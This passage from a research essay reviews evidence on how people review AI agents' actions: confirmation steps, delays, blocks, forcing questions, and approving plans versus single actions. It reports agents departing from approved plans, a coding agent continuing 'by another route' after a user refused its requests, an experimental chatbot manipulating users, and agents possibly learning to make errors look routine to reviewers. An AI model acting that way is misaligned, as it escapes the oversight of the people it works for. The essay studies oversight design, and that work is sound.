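Results from other trials are mixed. In a pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, three clinicians with only the justification prompt improved by 8.0 percentage points, and four with no intervention improved by 8.6. Those groups are too small to be strong evidence. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing* (2026) reviewed eight trials in children and found more consistent effects from accountability and performance feedback than from stand-alone digital tools. Where the trials reported on patients' health, lower prescribing did not come with more hospital admissions or worsening symptoms, so it is less likely that the interventions worked by discouraging treatment that patients needed.

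Two differences limit what these trials can show about AI agents. The first is how often people are asked for a reason. During the follow-up year, the clinicians had 7,489 visits in which antibiotics were inappropriate, or about 30 each. If visits were as frequent during the trial and a clinician tried to prescribe in a fifth of them, the box would have appeared about six times a year for each clinician. A developer who had to write a reason for each of 100 commands a day would soon be pasting the same words. The second difference is that the software could identify doubtful prescriptions from the diagnosis and showed the box only for those. An agent's software would need a similar way to pick out doubtful actions.

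### Reasons from a menu

Drug-ordering software warns doctors when two medicines may interact, and often prompts a doctor who overrides the warning for a reason. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) compared these reasons with patients' records. In 121 cases, the doctor appropriately overrode the warning and gave the reason "will monitor as recommended", but the records showed monitoring in only 43. In other cases, doctors said the patient had already taken the two drugs together, but the researchers found nothing in the records to confirm it.

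Some doctors may have intended to monitor the patient and forgotten, or monitored without recording it. But the records show no monitoring in about two thirds of these cases, so a hospital could not rely on the stated reason as proof of monitoring.

A drop-down menu gives reviewers an acceptable answer before they have thought of one. They can choose "will monitor" without reading which drugs are involved, and the entry looks the same whether they considered the risk or clicked the first item. If no colleague reads the entries, reviewers face no consequences for a false one.

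Writing a reason for a colleague is more demanding. A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic for a cough has to state something about this patient, such as nine days of fever, and a colleague who reads the record can judge whether the reason makes sense. In the refund example, the manager can select "amounts verified" from a menu with one click. To tell the accountant that "the largest refund is $480, for a returned coat", the manager has to find the largest refund and look up what the customer bought, which exposes the error.

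No trial seems to have compared a menu with visible free text for the same decisions, so this explanation is plausible but untested. Reviewers can also start writing empty reasons if nobody reads them. They can now ask a language model to write the reason too, and a fluent paragraph is then no better evidence than a click that the reviewer thought about the decision.

### Accountability and automation bias

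Researchers have also tested holding people accountable without requiring a written reason for every decision. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick held some students accountable for how they used an automated aid. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. The result fits Skitka's finding that students who felt the aid let them hand off responsibility followed more of its wrong directives.

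Mosier and colleagues, however, found no significant effect on performance when they varied the accountability demands on professional pilots in simulated flights. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation did double-check it more and make fewer errors. But this finding comes from an analysis done after the experiment, and it may be that conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and check more.

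The difference may exist because pilots already feel responsible for a flight, so an experimenter can add little to that feeling, while students in a laboratory start with almost nothing at stake. Wilkins notes in a thesis at Arizona State University that most research on accountability has studied how people deal with each other, and that it is unclear how well the findings apply to automation.

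Users of AI agents probably fall between the two groups. A developer cares whether a command destroys their own work, but may feel less responsible for a shared server that a colleague maintains, so accountability can help most with the server. It also matters what reviewers are accountable for. They have a reason to check actions if they must explain wrong approvals, but a reason to approve if they must explain delays. Reviewers who fear blame only for harmful approvals may reject everything doubtful to protect themselves, which would raise the false rejection rate.

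### What an answer teaches the agent

Developers can use reviewers' answers to change how an agent behaves. How much they can learn depends on the type of answer.

An approval or rejection gives at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A predictable answer gives less. If reviewers approve 97% of requests, the average is

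−0.97 × log₂(0.97) − 0.03 × log₂(0.03) ≈ 0.19 bits.

An edit provides a corrected version, which developers can use in several ways. They can train the model to imitate it. They can also train on the pair, the agent's original and the reviewer's correction. In a common version of this method, a second model gives each action a score, r, and a formula converts the difference between the scores into the probability that a person would prefer the edited action:

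P(edited preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_edited − r_original))

If the two actions have equal scores, the probability is 50%, and if the edited action scores 2 points higher, it is 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the reviewers' corrections more probable, and developers then train the agent to produce high-scoring actions. A third approach leaves the model unchanged and uses software to summarise past edits as a written preference and add it to the agent's instructions for similar tasks.

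An edit doesn't include the reviewer's reason. A change from $480 to $48 fits the rule "copy the amount from the order record", but also "keep refunds below $50" and "divide by ten". A comment that says "use the order record" identifies the right rule and applies to orders the reviewer never saw. The agent still has to interpret the comment correctly. *Who Pays the Review Cost* cites an evaluation in which software successfully converted up to 31% of reviewers' comments into code changes, though current models probably do better.

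Editing part of a draft also seems to imply approval of the rest. If the manager corrects the $480 but overlooks the customer who returned nothing, training on the edited batch teaches the agent that the email to that customer was right. Physicians in Biro's simulation left planted errors in many of the drafts they edited, so the problem would be common if agents learned from such edits.

Unread approvals do more damage because there are so many of them. In the earlier example, 2% of the 1,000 requests were harmful. Reviewer A, who read carefully, approved 970, of which 5 (0.5%) were harmful. A reviewer who caught 13.6% of the harmful requests, like Anthropic's testers, and rejected 3% of the sound ones would approve about 968, of which 17 (1.8%) would be harmful. That share is close to the original 2%, so this second reviewer's approval is almost no evidence that an action is safe.

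If a developer labels all 968 as good examples, the agent learns from 17 harmful actions as if a person had endorsed them. The training also rewards actions that look routine to a hurried reader, whether or not they are right. The agent may then get better at making its actions look routine, which would make its remaining errors harder to catch. A company could make a similar mistake without any training, by citing the approvals as proof that the agent needs less supervision.

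Google's code-review tool collects a more useful signal by letting developers click "Not useful" on warnings from automated checks. According to Sadowski and colleagues, Google fixes or disables checks that attract many such clicks. Developers can continue their work without clicking, so a click probably reflects an opinion. A reviewer of an agent's action has to give some answer before the work continues, so an approval may not reflect one. The agent's developers could therefore count an approval as endorsement only when there is other evidence that the reviewer was checking, such as having opened an order record or caught a planted error in the same session, and treat the remaining approvals as missing answers.

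## Steps a reviewer must complete before approving

A required step is something the reviewer must do before the approve button works, such as filling in a reason box, retyping a name, waiting a few seconds or getting a colleague's permission. It makes approving harder without giving the reviewer any new options for handling the action. Its designer hopes that the reviewer will spend the extra effort on checking.

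Whether a required step prevents a bad approval depends on why the reviewer would otherwise have given it. Some bad approvals are slips, in which the reviewer does something unintended, such as approving a deletion on the live database while thinking it's the test copy. Others come from inattention, when the relevant fact is on the screen but the reviewer doesn't take it in. Still others are wrong judgments, in which the reviewer takes in the facts but draws the wrong conclusion.

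| Required step | In the refund example | Failure it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Retyping | The manager types the number of customers who will get an email | Slip |
| Waiting | The approve button stays grey for three seconds | Slip or inattention |
| Moving through the key text | The manager moves the pointer across the largest amounts | Inattention |
| Answering a question | The manager states what the agent assumed about who is owed money | Wrong judgment |
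| Judging before seeing the suggestion | The manager works out the refunds from the returns ledger, then sees the agent's list | Wrong judgment, through anchoring |
| A block that only someone else can lift | The accountant has to release any refund above $200 | Wrong judgment |

A step that prevents one kind of mistake may not prevent another. Retyping the database's name could alert a reviewer who has the wrong database open, but it wouldn't help a reviewer who wrongly believes that nobody needs the live data.

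### Clicking or retyping a patient's identity

The best experiments on required steps come from hospitals, where doctors using computers sometimes order drugs and tests in the wrong patient's record. These errors are mostly slips. The doctor knows which patient needs the drug or test but has the wrong record open, often after an interruption.

In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) first measured how often clinicians placed orders for the wrong patient. They searched hospital records for orders that a clinician placed, cancelled within ten minutes, and then placed for a different patient within the next ten minutes. They phoned the clinicians about 223 of these events and confirmed that 170 (76%) were wrong-patient orders. They estimated that four hospitals had 5,246 wrong-patient orders in 2009. Columbia University's *Our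 Impact*, a summary of Adelman's research, gives the rate as 58 per 100,000 orders. Earlier estimates from voluntary reports were about nine a year for an average hospital.

The trial that followed ran from December 2010 to June 2011 and covered 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. The researchers randomly assigned each clinician to one of three groups. One group saw the patient's name, gender and age when they opened the order screen and had to click once to confirm them. Another had to retype the patient's initials, gender and age before the order screen would open. The control group had no extra step.

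Clicking lowered the odds of a wrong-patient event by 16% compared with no step (95% confidence interval 2% to 28%). Retyping lowered them by 40% (95% confidence interval 29% to 50%). The odds were therefore about 29% lower with retyping than with clicking.

This is unusually direct evidence that what a confirmation screen makes people do can affect how many errors they make, because clinicians were randomly assigned to one of two screens that covered the same fact at the same point in the work. But the clinicians who retyped also spent longer on the screen. Retyping took 6.6 seconds per session, so some of its advantage could come from the pause rather than the typing.

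Another reason for caution is that the count includes only errors that clinicians noticed and corrected within ten minutes. If typing the initials made clinicians so sure they had the right patient that they stopped checking afterwards, they would have corrected fewer of their remaining errors, and the count would have fallen even if they were making no fewer mistakes. Nothing in the trial suggests that this happened, but the count can't rule it out.

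The clinicians also started the orders themselves and already knew the right answer, while someone reviewing an agent's proposal may not know it. If the shop manager in the refund example has to retype the largest refund and copies "$480" from the agent's list, the manager repeats the agent's error. Retyping "live-customers" before a deletion is more useful, because a manager who meant to delete the test data would notice the mismatch.

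A smaller project had a similar result. Lombardi and colleagues (2016), in *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department*, made clinicians type the patient's initials and year of birth, and wrong-patient near misses fell by 35% in eight weeks. According to Garrod, Fox and Rutter (2023), in *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry*, some of these clinicians said they noticed they had the wrong patient before the prompt appeared. Expecting the prompt may have made them check earlier.

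### Two and a half seconds of waiting

Green, Hripcsak and colleagues tested a forced delay in five emergency departments (*Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, 2015). At the start of each ordering session, a dialog asked the clinician to confirm the patient's identity, and the clinician couldn't close it for 2.5 seconds. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30%. NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, reports a drop from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders.

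Two years later the rate was still 24.8% below its original level, so the dialog seems to have kept about four fifths of its effect. But the researchers didn't assign clinicians to groups at random, and other changes in the hospital over those two years could have affected the rate. For the short-term result, they also compared the emergency departments with inpatient wards and still found an improvement.

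The experiment can't show how much the delay itself contributed, because the dialog always included one. Clinicians kept the dialog open for 4.2 seconds on average, longer than required. They spent 4.9 seconds on it when they reported having the wrong patient and 4.1 seconds otherwise. The 30% reduction is larger than the 16% that Adelman's team got from a click without a delay, but the clinicians in that study worked in different hospitals, and not all of them worked in emergency departments.

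Preventing each error took 1.5 hours of doctors' time, or nearly 1,300 dialogs at 4.2 seconds each. Almost all of those dialogs were for orders that were already in the right record. The delay added an average of only 2.1 minutes to a doctor's shift. A hospital would probably accept that to prevent a dangerous drug order, though clinicians would soon have corrected many of the prevented errors themselves.

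### A photograph instead of a prompt

A hospital can also reduce slips without asking clinicians to do anything. Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, studied a Boston emergency department that had begun to photograph patients at registration and display the photographs at the top of their records. Across 2,558,746 orders, the rate of wrong-patient events was 186 per 100,000 without a photograph and 133 per 100,000 with one. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, clinicians and shifts, the odds of such an event were 43% lower with a photograph.

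That is about the same reduction as Adelman's team got from retyping, but the evidence is weaker because the study did not randomize which patients had photographs. The sickest patients were less likely to have one, and their doctors made fewer wrong-patient errors, so adjusting for severity made the photographs look more effective than the raw rates did.

The trend over time suggests a smaller effect. During the campaign, the share of orders with a photograph rose by about 2.2 percentage points a month. If photographs prevented 53 events per 100,000 orders, the department's overall rate should have fallen by about 1.1 per 100,000 each month. According to Salmasian and colleagues' figures, it fell by only 0.19. Photographs may well help, but something else about the patients who had them probably explains much of the difference.

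*Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) found 40% lower odds of a wrong-patient event in a paediatric hospital system when the record had a photograph. This result is in the same direction as the main comparison, and neither used random assignment.

Official guidance in the United States now favours photographs. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a revision of the national guide to identifying patients in electronic records. The guide rates the evidence for photographs as strong, as it does for scanning barcodes on patients' wristbands. None of its 14 listed recommendations requires retyping, although Columbia University reports that the guide has recommended entering a patient's initials, based on Adelman's trial.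 A "strong" rating requires studies that link a practice to improvement, but not randomised ones, so the guide's support for photographs doesn't mean that the evidence for them is better than the evidence for retyping.

People can get tired of answering a prompt, a problem that photographs avoid. Photographs work by giving the doctor a fact that is easy to recognise. An approval screen could similarly show the live database in a different colour from the test copy. It is harder to think of a picture that would reveal a wrong refund.

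### A block that only someone else can lift

Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a "nearly hard stop" on orders for a dangerous drug combination, the blood thinner warfarin and an antibiotic that can make it act too strongly. The computer blocked the order, and a doctor who still wanted it had to do more than click, usually by calling the pharmacy. Doctors in the control group worked under the hospitals' existing arrangement, in which pharmacists could intervene.

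According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, nearly 2,000 clinicians took part and triggered 342 alerts. The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded as desired to 57.2% of alerts with the block and 13.5% of alerts without it.

After six months, the university's research ethics board stopped the trial because four patients in the group with the block had received treatment late. The two groups together had only 342 alerts, so more than one in 100 alerts in the blocked group led to a delay that the board considered serious.

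The measure of success didn't capture this harm. Some patients need to take both drugs under close monitoring, so abandoning an order isn't always correct. The block probably lowered the doctors' criterion for abandoning an order, but the result doesn't show that they got better at telling which patients could safely take both drugs.

According to HCPLive, Strom advised using such blocks "extremely judiciously", where the doctor has no acceptable reason to proceed. His example was a drug that causes birth defects, ordered for a pregnant woman. An agent's owner could apply the same test. A block suits the deletion of a company's only backup, which almost nobody should approve alone. But a block on server restarts would cause trouble if someone needed to restart a server at night, while the colleague who could lift the block was asleep.

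A block does have an advantage over other steps, because it brings in a second person with different knowledge. The second students in Skitka's pairs had the same display as their partners and didn't reduce errors. But a pharmacist knows more about drug interactions than most doctors do, and the shop's accountant may have the returns ledger open.

### Making people touch the text

Computer security researchers have studied inattention more closely. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) designed what they call attractors, changes to a dialog that draw the user's eye to the most important information. Some were visual, such as highlighting. Others temporarily blocked the risky choice, for example until the user had moved the pointer across the key text or retyped it.

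In two of the three experiments, participants thought they were doing a task on another company's website that needed a browser add-on. The installation dialog contained clues that the software might be harmful. Participants whose dialog had a blocking attractor were less likely to ignore the clues than those who saw an ordinary dialog.

In their third experiment, participants answered the same dialog many times while one of its fields held nothing useful. Then the field changed to show information that mattered to the decision. Participants with blocking attractors were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as those without them.

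Everyone in that experiment had seen many dialogs, so it couldn't show how much attention people had lost. *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) therefore varied the amount of repetition. With an ordinary dialog, more repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to about a third. Dialogs that only made people wait also became less effective, but those that made people interact with the changing text lost much less of their effectiveness.

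Differences in pace and variety may explain why this result differs from the one in the emergency departments, where a dialog with a delay kept most of its effect for two years. Staff there saw about 30 dialogs per shift (an extra 2.1 minutes at 4.2 seconds each), spread over many hours and showing different patients. Bravo-Lillo's participants answered one dialog after another with almost nothing new in them. Users of coding agents can be in either position, depending on how often the agent asks and how similar its requests look.

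The security experiments simulated risk, and Bravo-Lillo's thesis, *Improving Computer Security Dialogs* (2014), notes that people are more willing to expose themselves to danger in a laboratory than in daily life. The interactive dialogs were also easy to design, since the designers knew which field would matter. In a long shell command, the harmful part might be the folder, one option or a web address in the middle. Software that highlights the wrong part would make the reviewer attend closely to something harmless.

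### Forcing people to think about AI advice

Even reviewers who pay attention and make no slips can miss a problem, because people may read an AI's suggestion and quickly agree with it even though it is wrong. A cognitive forcing function is a step meant to interrupt that agreement and make people reason about the decision. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor might have to name a second possible diagnosis before settling on the first.

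*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs meant to force people to think before accepting AI advice. Its 199 participants chose how to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with suggestions from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide for themselves before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than with designs that just showed the suggestion and an explanation.

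Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefit was larger for people with a high need for cognition, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. So a company can't assume that a forcing step will do much for the reviewers who are least inclined to check.

Having reviewers decide before they see the agent's answer directly counters anchoring, but it demands more effort from them than any other step. A manager who has worked out all 40 refunds from the ledger has done most of the agent's job. Asking the manager for an independent estimate of only the total, or of a few large refunds, would take less work.

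### Questions about an agent's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing questions on material closer to an agent's proposal. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, an AI system presented a list of planned steps and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans each contained one planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps), which the draft repeated.

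Participants rated how ready the plan and draft were, answered the questions for their group, rated them again and wrote feedback. The researchers used the feedback to judge whether people had found the error. The four groups differed in what came between the two ratings:

- Assumptions (45 people): they chose a step in the plan and identified what the AI had assumed when it included that step, from a list or in their own words.
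- What if (50 people): they picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed.
- Both (59 people): they answered the assumption questions and then the "what if" questions.
- No questions (60 people): they clicked "Proceed".

People who answered the assumption questions accepted faulty work least often, and those who answered the "what if" questions accepted it most often. The difference between the two groups was fairly small, with a Cramér's V of 0.19 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1. For overall accuracy, which also counts needless criticism of sound plans, Cramér's V was 0.12. Both tests treated each person's answers to different tasks as if they came from different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

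Neither the assumption questions alone nor both kinds of question together reliably beat having no questions. Asking both kinds also didn't reliably beat asking only the assumption questions. The experiment therefore supports one kind of question over the other, but gives much weaker support for adding questions at all.

A second analysis, which allowed for differences between people and tasks, gave the assumption group lower odds of accurate feedback than the group with no questions (an odds ratio of 0.45). It ranked all four groups in the opposite order to the raw results and reversed the finding that people did worse on plans with errors. A mistake in how the researchers coded the outcome would produce this pattern, and correcting it would change the odds ratio to about 2.2 in favour of the assumption questions. The paper doesn't mention such a mistake, so the comparison with no questions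 remains unsettled.

The questions didn't measurably add to participants' overall mental load. Participants rated the two kinds of question together as the most helpful for giving feedback, even though the combination didn't improve their results. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that people found the "what if" questions more helpful than the assumption questions, but the two ratings did not differ reliably. In separate interviews with 12 people, six preferred the assumption questions and four the "what if" questions. People's preferences are therefore a poor basis for choosing a step, as Buçinca's study had already suggested.

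The interviews suggest how the questions work. Five of the 12 people normally went straight to the draft. Both kinds of question sent people back to plan steps they hadn't examined, and often to the source documents too. One participant, who didn't know where to start checking, chose a step and realised that the AI had assumed it had information that the task didn't provide. Similarly, asking the manager "What did the agent assume about who is owed money?" could lead them to ask whether everyone in the refund batch had returned something.

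Participants knew their job was to give feedback and could earn a bonus for doing it well. A developer who wants an agent to continue working has less reason to answer thoughtfully. An AI model also wrote the assumption questions, and a model that has misunderstood a task might leave out the assumption it got wrong.

### Where forcing steps have failed

Vejandla and colleagues (2026) tested three forcing steps with 373 people who made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. According to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), none of the steps reduced the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

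Whether a pause helps may depend on the type of decision. Someone choosing an ingredient can often work out the answer by thinking harder, but nobody can deduce from a short description whether a patient will become violent. If reviewers lack good evidence, a pause is unlikely to change their conclusion. The same would apply to a reviewer asked to think carefully about a command in a programming language they don't know.

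In an experiment by Poonsiriwong's team, 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot. At set points, the chatbot tried to manipulate them, for example by flattering them or promoting a brand. Without a warning, participants followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. A warning at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. When participants also had to write a reply to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which was not reliably different from the rate with no warning or the rate with the warning alone.

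The experiment had about 30 people in each group, too few to show that the required reply did harm. The results do suggest that the warning was the useful part. It told people which message to distrust, which a step attached to every request doesn't do.

Giving people a complete explanation can also work better than making them fill in part of it themselves. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) gave people AI suggestions for finding the shortest path through a network or correcting short texts. Some saw only part of the explanation and had to fill in the rest. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but that complete explanations reduced it further.

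Evidence from medicine is just as mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals trained in cognitive errors made fewer wrong diagnoses, and another study in which training medical students in forcing strategies made no difference. Both studies tested habits that people had to remember to use, rather than steps that an interface required. *Who Does What?* (2026), which examines the roles people give to language models, cites research suggesting that forcing functions can make automation bias worse.

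### Completing the step without thinking

The main objection to all these steps is that reviewers get used to them. A reviewer who has typed "delete" a hundred times may stop reading what will be deleted, just as Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions.

In the emergency department Lombardi and colleagues studied, the prompt covered about three quarters of the screen and left the patient's details visible behind it, so a clinician could copy the initials and year of birth without considering whether this was the right patient. They also found that the step took 6.2 seconds at first but 4.0 seconds for clinicians who were used to it. Either faster typing or less thought could explain the difference.

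The objection is too strong as a general claim, because Green's dialog still seemed to prevent errors after two years. Clinicians in Adelman's trial averaged about 220 ordering sessions, so novelty alone doesn't explain that result either. A step's effectiveness seems to depend on whether the reviewer can complete it without using the fact that separates a good action from a bad one. The word "delete" is the same for every database, and although a database's name is different each time, the reviewer can copy it from the request. But a manager who has to type the number of parcels in the returns room must go and count them.

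If the shop's software already has the correct refund in the order record, it can compare that figure with the agent's and catch the $480 without asking anyone to retype it. A required step is more useful when the software doesn't have the information needed for the check, or when only the person knows what they meant to do.

People also avoid steps that get in their way. The earlier edition of the US patient-identification guide recommended that hospitals let clinicians open only one record at a time. Weatherford and colleagues report that the revision dropped this advice because later studies, including a randomised trial, found no reduction in wrong-patient orders. Clinicians had got around the limit by using colleagues' logins or giving orders verbally. Staff can also get around wristband barcodes by scanning a copy of the wristband away from the bed, so that the computer records an identity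 check that didn't happen.

Users of coding agents can avoid a required step more easily, by switching to a mode that doesn't ask for approval or by setting a broad standing approval rule. A step that annoys them enough could therefore reduce how many actions people review. An experiment that measures only people who complete the step would miss this.

The total time a step adds depends mostly on how many requests require it. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and retyping raises the catch rate by 10 percentage points. The reviewer would have to retype something for 10,000 requests to stop one more harmful action, which at 6.6 seconds each takes about 18 hours. If software could pick out the riskiest twentieth of the requests, and all the harmful ones were among them, the same benefit would take 55 minutes. The reviewer would also see the step less often and have less chance to get used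 to it. But the reviewer would not have to complete the step for any harmful action the software missed.

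## Approving a plan, a single action or a standing rule

A designer can also change how much a single request covers. An agent can ask a reviewer to approve a whole plan before it starts, each action as it comes up, or a standing rule for a class of future actions.

Suppose the online shop's agent begins with a plan of three steps: find the customers who returned something, look up what the shop owes each of them, and email them the amounts. The manager can see that the agent would promise refunds before anyone has inspected the returned goods. But the plan doesn't include the $480, because the agent hasn't looked up any amounts yet. The later request to send 40 emails includes it but doesn't show how the agent picked the customers. A rule that allows all refund emails contains no customers or amounts, so the manager has to judge emails that nobody has written yet.

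| What the manager approves | What the manager can judge | What the manager can't see |
|---|---|---|
| A plan | Whether the steps would achieve the purpose | The names and amounts |
| A single action | The names and amounts | How the action fits into the rest of the work |
| A standing rule | Whether such actions are usually acceptable | The actions themselves |

*An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found that the plans programmers save with their code most often list the steps, the files involved and how to test the result. A reviewer can tell from such a plan whether the agent intends to work in the right files, but usually not which commands it will run.

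Changing a plan takes little effort because the agent hasn't done the work yet. One programmer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) reviews the plan first so that the agent doesn't do a lot of expensive work on a vague request. Developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) drafted plans with their agents to bring out assumptions and missing details before the agents started work.

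### Why users reject more plans than actions

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that users scrutinise plans more. That may be true, but there are other explanations.

A plan contains more to object to. Suppose a user objects to 3% of individual decisions and rejects a plan if they object to any decision in it. For a plan with 16 decisions, the chance of rejection is

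1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%.

Objections to different parts of a plan aren't really independent, and nobody has counted the decisions in a typical plan. The calculation only shows that users could reject plans 13 times as often without checking any part more carefully.

Plans are also more likely to be wrong, because people ask for them when a task is unclear, and an agent's first proposal is then more likely to miss what the user wanted. xAI's *Plan Mode*, a guide to the company's coding agent, recommends plans for ambiguous or far-reaching changes and advises users to skip them for renames and obvious bug fixes.

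Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to steer the agent. *Choose a permission mode*, a guide to Claude Code, lists three ways to approve a finished plan and one other option, to keep planning. In the coding agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), users can only approve the plan or send it back with feedback. A user who wants to change only one of ten steps may therefore send back the whole plan. Anthropic doesn't say which answers it counted as rejections.

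In a spreadsheet experiment with no planted errors, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026, *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*) had 24 people use an agent both with and without a planning stage, on tasks such as making a household budget. Ten of them (42%) changed the first plan they saw, close to the 39% in Claude Code. The tasks had no single right answer, so many of these changes were probably preferences rather than corrections.

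Planning saved some rework. Participants made an average of 1.4 requests for changes to the finished spreadsheet when they had planned, compared with 2.2 when they hadn't. Much of the benefit seems to have come from questions the agent asked before it wrote the plan, since participants stated 44% of their requirements in reply. The final spreadsheets were similar with or without planning. Only two participants edited the plan directly, although 14 said they liked being able to.

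Finally, users probably see fewer plans than permission prompts, so they may have more patience for each one. Permission prompts can come dozens or hundreds of times a day, but Anthropic doesn't report how often plans appear. Even when people see only a few plans, they can judge them badly.

### Plans and actions in six everyday tasks

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people the same six tasks to complete with an agent in a simulation. The agent wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action. Participants could change the plan, the actions, both or neither, depending on which of four groups they were assigned to.

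Participants who could change the plan could rewrite, add, delete or split steps. Participants who could change the actions saw each one before it ran. They could let it proceed, send written feedback and get a new proposal, or choose an action themselves and fill in its details. They could also ask the agent to repeat a step if they didn't like the result.

The table shows how often each group ended with a correct result.

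| Task | Agent's plan | Could change neither | Could change the plan | Could change the actions | Could change both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Sound | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | Sound | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
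| Plan a trip | Sound | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |

Editing the plan helped with the currency task. The user wanted to buy euros and sell dollars, but the agent put both transactions under one main step. Since each step became a single action, the agent bought the euros and never sold the dollars. Participants who could edit the plan could fix this by splitting the step, as the tutorial had explained, but only about one in eight of them got both transactions done.

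Editing made the sound plans worse. The three sound plans were rated 5.0 out of 5 before editing and averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 afterwards. The decline was clearest in the alarm task, where editing the plan reliably reduced the share of correct results. He et al. don't trace the decline to particular edits, but participants deleted steps 394 times and added them 183 times. At least one participant found the plans far too detailed, so some people may have removed details that the agent needed.

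In the trip task, the researchers rated the agent's plan as perfect, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request when it carried out the plan. Changing the plan wouldn't have been an obvious remedy, because it was already correct. People who could change the actions had a chance to correct the choice of itinerary, and their success rate rose from 6% to 23%. Seeing the error at the right moment wasn't enough for most of them, who still ended with a wrong result.

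He et al. expected that working on a plan would help people judge when to trust it. In every group, participants' trust was well calibrated about half the time, meaning that they trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one. Participants who couldn't edit the plans distrusted about 13% of the flawed plans and about 13% of the sound ones, which gives a d′ of zero.

That result is partly due to how the researchers classified plans. They counted the credit card plan as flawed because it lacked a step to look up the full card number, yet it led to a correct result 78% of the time when nobody intervened, so trusting it was reasonable. The currency plan is a fairer test because it always failed unless somebody changed it. At most 20% of the people who couldn't edit that plan distrusted it.

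The researchers' explanation is that the plans looked plausible, as each had a clear numbered structure and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant admitted leaving most plans alone because they looked fine. Of the 121 people who had editing tools, 104 changed at least one plan, so the tools weren't too hard to find. Being involved increased people's workload and lowered their confidence, but didn't make their trust more accurate.

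The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, and a current agent would make few of these mistakes. The success rates are therefore weak evidence about today's products. How people judge plans may have changed less, because newer models' plans look at least as convincing.

The experiment also weakens the case that users check plans carefully because they see so few, since its participants saw only six and most accepted the flawed ones. There is so far no good evidence that users check plans well, though a high rejection rate could mean that they do.

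### What a plan's approval settles

An agent can depart from a plan after a person has approved it. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, describe the plans that developers put in an agent's instructions as "only advisory", because the software doesn't enforce them. They examined 21,120 runs in which a coding agent tried to fix bugs. In most runs, the agent had instructions to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduced the bug, fix the bug and check the fix, or a variation on those steps.

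Agents often skipped steps in the plan, changed their order or added others. GPT-5 mini, for example, usually skipped the test that reproduced the bug. Compliance dropped by 13% on a harder set of bugs. Repeating the plan to the agent every five steps reduced these deviations and led to more successful fixes.

These plans were general instructions from developers, and no user had approved them for a particular task. The models were also small or are now old. Current agents may follow plans more closely, but they can still depart from a plan unless software prevents it. For example, the shop's agent might be approved to take amounts from the order records, find that the records are unavailable and use a figure from an old email instead. The manager who approved the plan would learn about the change only by reviewing the later action or the result.

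In Claude Code, approving a plan can also determine whether the user later reviews the agent's edits. The three approval options in *Choose a permission mode* let the user start in auto mode, accept the agent's edits to files, or review each edit manually. The first two act like standing rules for the rest of the task. By choosing one of them, a user who has read the plan carefully could still give up the chance to look at the edits that carry it out.

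Rejecting an action stops that action, but it may leave the agent free to reach the same result in another way. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use agents for software work. One had refused several requests from Codex while debugging. Codex then stopped asking and continued by another route, and the user couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that products let users choose between refusing one action and ruling out the whole approach.

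### Rules that users write themselves

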